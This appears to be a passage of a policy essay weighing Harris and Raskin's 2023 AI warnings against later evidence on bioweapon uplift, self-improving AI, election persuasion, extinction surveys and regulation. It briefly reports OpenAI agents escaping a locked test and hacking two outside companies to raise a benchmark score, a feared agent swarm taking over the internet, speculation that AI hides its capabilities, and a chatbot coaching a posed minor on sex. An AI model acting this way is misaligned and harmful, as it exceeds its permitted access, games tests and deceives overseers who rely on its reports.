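In an early test, Mouton and colleagues at the research organization RAND had teams play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts who graded the plans found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were (*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024).

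Plans and instructions also leave out the practical skill that laboratory work demands. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but by margins that could be due to chance.

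This is the best direct evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that a chatbot turns an amateur into a threat. It is weaker evidence about people who already have training. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it used models from mid-2025.

Developers have become more cautious since then. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold, for help with existing weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden increase in ability ahead of time. Anthropic is also rating its own products, and its ratings don't cover open-weight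 models, whose safeguards users can remove.

### AI that improves AI

Raskin said in a talk in March that "nukes don't make stronger nukes", but "AI makes stronger AI", and the guests repeated the idea to Rogan. The talk supported it with three examples. In the first, researchers had a model write its own training material, keep whatever raised its test scores, and learn from that. In the second, a model edited programs and made a quarter of them 2.5 times faster, though Raskin granted that nobody had fully applied the model to its own code. The third was Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which he said existed to turn videos and podcasts into more text for training. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos.

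In all three, people designed the procedure and AI sped up one step. Raskin nevertheless expected progress on a "double exponential curve", in which the rate of growth keeps growing. He pointed out that professional forecasters had badly underestimated AI in mathematics. In 2021 they predicted that a model would score 52% on a set of competition problems in four years, and it took less than one. His own forecast was too high. He said models would probably reach 100% on such tests in 2023, but they didn't pass 90% on the competition problems until 2024.

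*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides much better evidence. It tested whether a model can decide which experiments are worth running, a part of research that people had expected to keep doing themselves for longer. Contestants worked on eight open-ended AI research problems. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so a contestant's results depended on what it chose to try and what it concluded. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

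If that rate held for a year, the gain would be sixteenfold, but ten months of results on eight tasks are a weak basis for that projection. Choosing better experiments also doesn't speed up AI development by the same factor, because training a large model still takes time and many chips. Even so, the claim that AI can improve AI is far better supported now than when Harris and Raskin made it.

### Culture and elections

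Their forecasts about culture and politics are harder to check. The guests told Rogan that "in the next four to five years" AI would generate most cultural content, which means by some point between December 2027 and December 2028. By one measure, this happened early. Graphite, a marketing company, ran a sample of English-language web articles through an AI detector and estimated that by November 2024 about half of new ones were AI-written. The share then leveled off, and few of the AI-written articles ranked high in Google's search results.

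The same gap between what AI produces and what people choose exists in music. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that wholly AI-generated songs made up 34% of daily uploads but about 0.5% of listening. If the forecast is about what gets published, it may well come true, but AI-made work is a much smaller share of what people read and hear.

Raskin's line that "2024 will be the last human election" comes from the March talk. He meant that in later elections people would be figureheads and the side with "the greater compute power" would win by using AI to write messages, test them on the whole population, and run bots that befriend voters over several years. Because the prediction is about elections after 2024, those held that year can't disprove it, but they are evidence of how far the technology had come.

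The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral AI fakes during Britain's general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, found no intent to deceive in half of their cases, including campaign material and satire. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

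Chatbot conversations are more effective than fake pictures at persuading voters. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US presidential election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier researchers had measured for campaign videos. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

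Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. It bears on what Raskin in March called "AlphaPersuade", an AI that practices persuasion until it surpasses any human. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing them how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than model size or tailoring the message to the individual, which counts against Raskin's prediction that computing power would decide elections. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

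In both studies, participants had agreed to a political conversation with a machine. A campaign would first have to get voters to start one, and opposing campaigns can use the same tools.

### The extinction statistic

Near the start of the March talk, Harris said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". He asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

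The figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. Only 162 received the question that Harris quoted, and their median answer was 10%. The question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and Harris left out the second half. A separate group received a broader question, about AI causing the same outcomes for any reason, and their median answer was 5%. The broader question should logically have produced the higher number, so the answers were far from precise.

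A much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave similar results. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, with a response rate of about 15%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than two thirds also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Harris's "half" is at the top of the range, but the concern was widespread among those who answered.

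The comparison with the plane is misleading because aircraft engineers can base their estimates on test flights and past crashes. AI researchers had no such record, and their forecasts varied greatly with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When others were asked about every occupation instead, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

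## What they proposed, and what was done from 2024 to 2026

Experts' forecasts were too far apart for anyone to base a policy on a predicted date, but most of what Harris and Raskin proposed did not depend on one. They wanted to change what a company must do before it releases a model and what it must pay if the model does harm, and they hoped public pressure would make governments act.

### The remedies

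The request for a slower public release comes from the March talk. Harris compared releasing models to testing nuclear bombs above ground, which governments had agreed to stop. According to The Singju Post, he wanted people to presume a model was unsafe until its maker showed otherwise, as they do with drugs and airplanes. This would move the burden of proof to the developer, since software companies can normally sell a product until somebody proves it does damage. But a drug trial tests a known use, and Harris said nobody could tell what else a model might be able to do, so in practice a regulator would have to require tests for particular dangers, such as help with weapons.

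In March, Raskin described how Facebook had tried to limit its LLaMA model to researchers with a sign-up form, and how somebody had leaked it within days. He then offered two more remedies. One was "know your customer", a rule borrowed from banking, which requires a company to find out who is getting access to a new model. The rule cannot work for a model that anyone can download. The other was liability. Raskin compared a developer to a parent whose child breaks something in a supermarket, and thought the developer should pay for the damage even if the model had leaked.

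The guests repeated only the second of these to Rogan, as far as the quotations in Deciphr AI show: "We have to create costs and liability for doing things that actually create harm." Liability works like the penalty in the two-firm example, but only if a victim can trace the harm to a company. Raskin raised a similar difficulty in 2023, when he and Harris spoke with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. Tang suggested ranking companies by how quickly they fixed the harms people reported. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Conversation with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin*, Raskin replied that such rankings suit sudden harms with a clear cause and would push companies toward slow, diffuse harms.

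In the episode they also asked for better security. "You're only as safe as you are secure," one of them said, because stealing a finished model costs far less than developing one. A thief can also strip out the safeguards. They wanted companies to compete to release "defense dominant" AI, which strengthens society, instead of "cannon-like" AI, which favors attackers. A program that finds software flaws could help defenders, but attackers can use it too. In March 2023, Raskin had shown GPT finding a weakness in an email server's code and then writing a program to exploit it. Whether such a tool favors defense depends on who gets it first and how fast defenders can fix the flaws.

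### Machines that help people agree

The guests gave Tang's work as their example of AI strengthening a democracy. Taiwan has used a program called Polis since 2015. Participants vote on one another's short statements but cannot reply to them, and the software sorts people into groups that vote alike. One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement supported by 60% of each of two groups scores 0.36, so it ranks above one supported by all of one group and 30% of the other, which scores 0.30 despite having higher average support (65%). Generative AI can draft new statements that might appeal to both groups.

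In March 2024 the Taiwanese government invited people by text message to discuss online scams, and 447 of them met in small video groups. They wanted advertisers to prove their identity and platforms to pay for losses from unsigned advertisements. Tang, the former minister, told an interviewer for archive.tw (2025) that the legislature passed the resulting laws in May and July, although no party had a majority. By Tang's own assessment, deepfake ads had since essentially disappeared. Platform liability was proposed before the meeting. In archive.tw's *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig* (2023), Tang described a law already in effect that could make Meta share a victim's losses if it ignored a warning about a fake ad.

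Hardly anyone favors scams, so this was an easier case than a treaty between rivals. The "Alpha treaty" that the guests imagined would have to find agreements where interests conflict. AlphaGo improved by playing millions of games in which the rules determined who won. Negotiators have no such score, since each side judges a treaty differently and may lie about what it wants. Researchers have made modest progress with ordinary citizens. A Google DeepMind team reported in *Science* in October 2024 that members of British discussion groups preferred an AI mediator's summary of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time.

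### California and Washington

California nearly adopted several of the remedies in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, guard them against theft and be able to shut them down. The state's attorney general could have sued over serious harm, and companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were put to risky uses, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

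President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting requirement. California partly filled the gap in September, when Newsom signed Senate Bill 53. Large developers must now publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The law does not require developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and it creates no new liability for the harm a model does.

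Federal officials began to control model releases in 2026, though in a less orderly way. An executive order in June set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Together, these measures worked much like a licensing system, though no law had created one.

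These controls slow public release, as Harris and Raskin asked. But a company can meet a burden of proof only if it knows what it has to prove, and case-by-case decisions are a poor substitute for a published standard.

### The race to intimacy in court

In the March talk, Harris and Raskin predicted that social media's competition for attention would become a "race to intimacy", in which companies try to make their chatbot the user's closest companion. Raskin had tried the new chatbot in Snapchat while posing as a 13-year-old girl. The chatbot responded encouragingly when he wrote that a man 18 years older was taking her away for her birthday, and it suggested candles and music for her first sexual experience.

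In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk with chatbots that play invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after months of intimate conversations with one of the chatbots. Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Her lawyers argued that the app was a defective product, and CHT gave them expert advice.

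The defendants replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to rule at that stage that the output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed, including those about the app's design. In October, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

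The case supports the argument for liability because a company gave up part of its business while facing lawsuits and public criticism. It also shows a limit of liability, since the courts took up the matter only after a child had died. The settlement meant no jury decided whether the design caused the death, and its terms are private, so other companies cannot tell what a similar product might cost them. As evidence for the race to intimacy, the case shows that the product Harris and Raskin feared exists and can be dangerous for a vulnerable user, but not how often that happens.

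### "Aren't we just going to lose to China?"

Harris raised this objection himself in March 2023. He first answered that a country weakens itself by releasing technology that divides its people, as he believed social media had done. He and Raskin also said that the Chinese government considered language models too hard to control to release widely, that Chinese developers caught up by using open American models, and that US limits on chip exports were working. They concluded that if the United States released models more slowly, China would slow down too.

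Beijing's caution had eased by August 2023, when Baidu opened its chatbot to the Chinese public with government approval. The point about open models was sound at the time, and later that year the Chinese start-up 01.AI released a strong model built on the design of Meta's LLaMA. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and American firms were building on them, so holding back American open models would no longer deprive Chinese developers of much.

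Slower release could still matter because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". Distillers need access to the stronger model, so a later release would delay them, and checks on customers would hinder them. It is hard to say how much time this would gain, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have also developed their own training methods.

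The claim about chips has held up better. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money. Export controls can therefore delay Chinese developers, but this effect does not depend on how quickly American companies release their models.

### The companies ask to slow down

People inside the laboratories had warned Harris by telephone in 2023, and in 2026 the laboratories gave warnings publicly. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new leading models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity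 test. Altman said OpenAI had to pause its own training, and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later and listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signers wanted mechanisms ready for a future slowdown, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but did not yet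 ask anyone to slow down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did ask for one in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was now doing much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

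Amodei also wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument against the six-month pause in training that Harris and Raskin had endorsed, but a weaker one against the slower release they asked for in the talk, which would have given lawmakers and schools time to prepare regardless of what researchers learned.

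On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Axios, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, believes AI can be built safely, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

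The 2023 proposal was a rule about release, so it would have come too late for some dangers that the waiting period addresses. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing either model.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits at about the same time. Congress had passed little by then. Stanton expected that to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may resist (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

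### Who would hold the power

Amodei's proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. For example, large companies might welcome expensive requirements because smaller competitors could not afford them.

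The computer scientist Timnit Gebru used the same phrase but wanted a different remedy. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argued that executives advertise their systems as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves in order to avoid liability for faulty products under existing laws. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Noah also wanted regulation, but not on terms set by Anthropic and OpenAI.

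In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Amodei's November proposal partly meets this objection, because a government that could block training would have power over Anthropic too. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies from the strictest rules, as California did in SB 53. Neither point shows that the companies will accept strict rules once Congress starts to write them.

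Strict rules would concentrate power in another way. If companies keep their best models to themselves while research continues, a few executives and officials will have abilities that nobody else has. Harris and Raskin raised this problem with Rogan when they asked whom he would trust. A law with published standards and court appeals would be safer than the 2026 arrangement, which relied on export controls and requests to individual companies.

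Open-weight models spread that power more widely, and Tang defended them to Harris and Raskin in 2023 despite having signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Tang said they let people reproduce a model's harms on their own laptops, and that Llama 2 had made alignment cheaper. Harris suspected that Meta was playing down the risks. Tang was defending only models "at this current level", which were not yet causing widespread harm, so the defense doesn't rule out restricting much more capable ones. Such restrictions would be politically difficult. In July 2026, nearly every major technology company urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic, often accused of wanting a ban on open-weight models, said it had never advocated one.

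### Harris, Raskin and Rogan since the episode

Harris and Raskin have put much of their effort into public pressure. In the March talk, Harris had described how *The Day After* reached Soviet viewers in 1987, four years after Americans saw it, and said it helped both countries understand what they were risking. The pair now appear in a film about AI, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in theaters on 27 March 2026. Its director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and asks AI executives, researchers and critics what sort of world his child will live in. When the film reached Netflix in September, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) told readers that together they could create "massive public pressure". The film presents the executives and their critics to the same audience, but not in the live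 exchange Raskin had wanted.

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) directs viewers to its AI Roadmap, a set of seven principles with proposed laws and design standards, and to the Human Movement, which recruits people to campaign for them. Some of the roadmap repeats the March talk almost word for word. "The burden of proof belongs to the builder, not the public," CHT writes, and it wants AI companies to face the same liability as carmakers and drug companies. CHT now goes further than the talk did by opposing AI that imitates people to win their trust, seeking to protect meaningful work, and calling for internationally agreed limits.

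Harris's warnings have become more urgent. In November 2025 he appeared on The Diary Of A CEO, in an episode whose title included a two-year warning and a call for protests (transcribed by The Singju Post). In September 2026 he blamed the AI race on companies, countries and billionaires' egos in TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies* (2026), but saw some reason for optimism. He discussed the danger again that week in Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026), after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

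Rogan has kept inviting people who fear AI. In July 2025 he spoke with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody will be able to control a superintelligent system. Rogan suggested that an AI might already be hiding how capable it is, and said he would do the same in its place. This worry is closer to Harris and Raskin's story about the CAPTCHA than to Rogan's own metaphor of the electronic butterfly.
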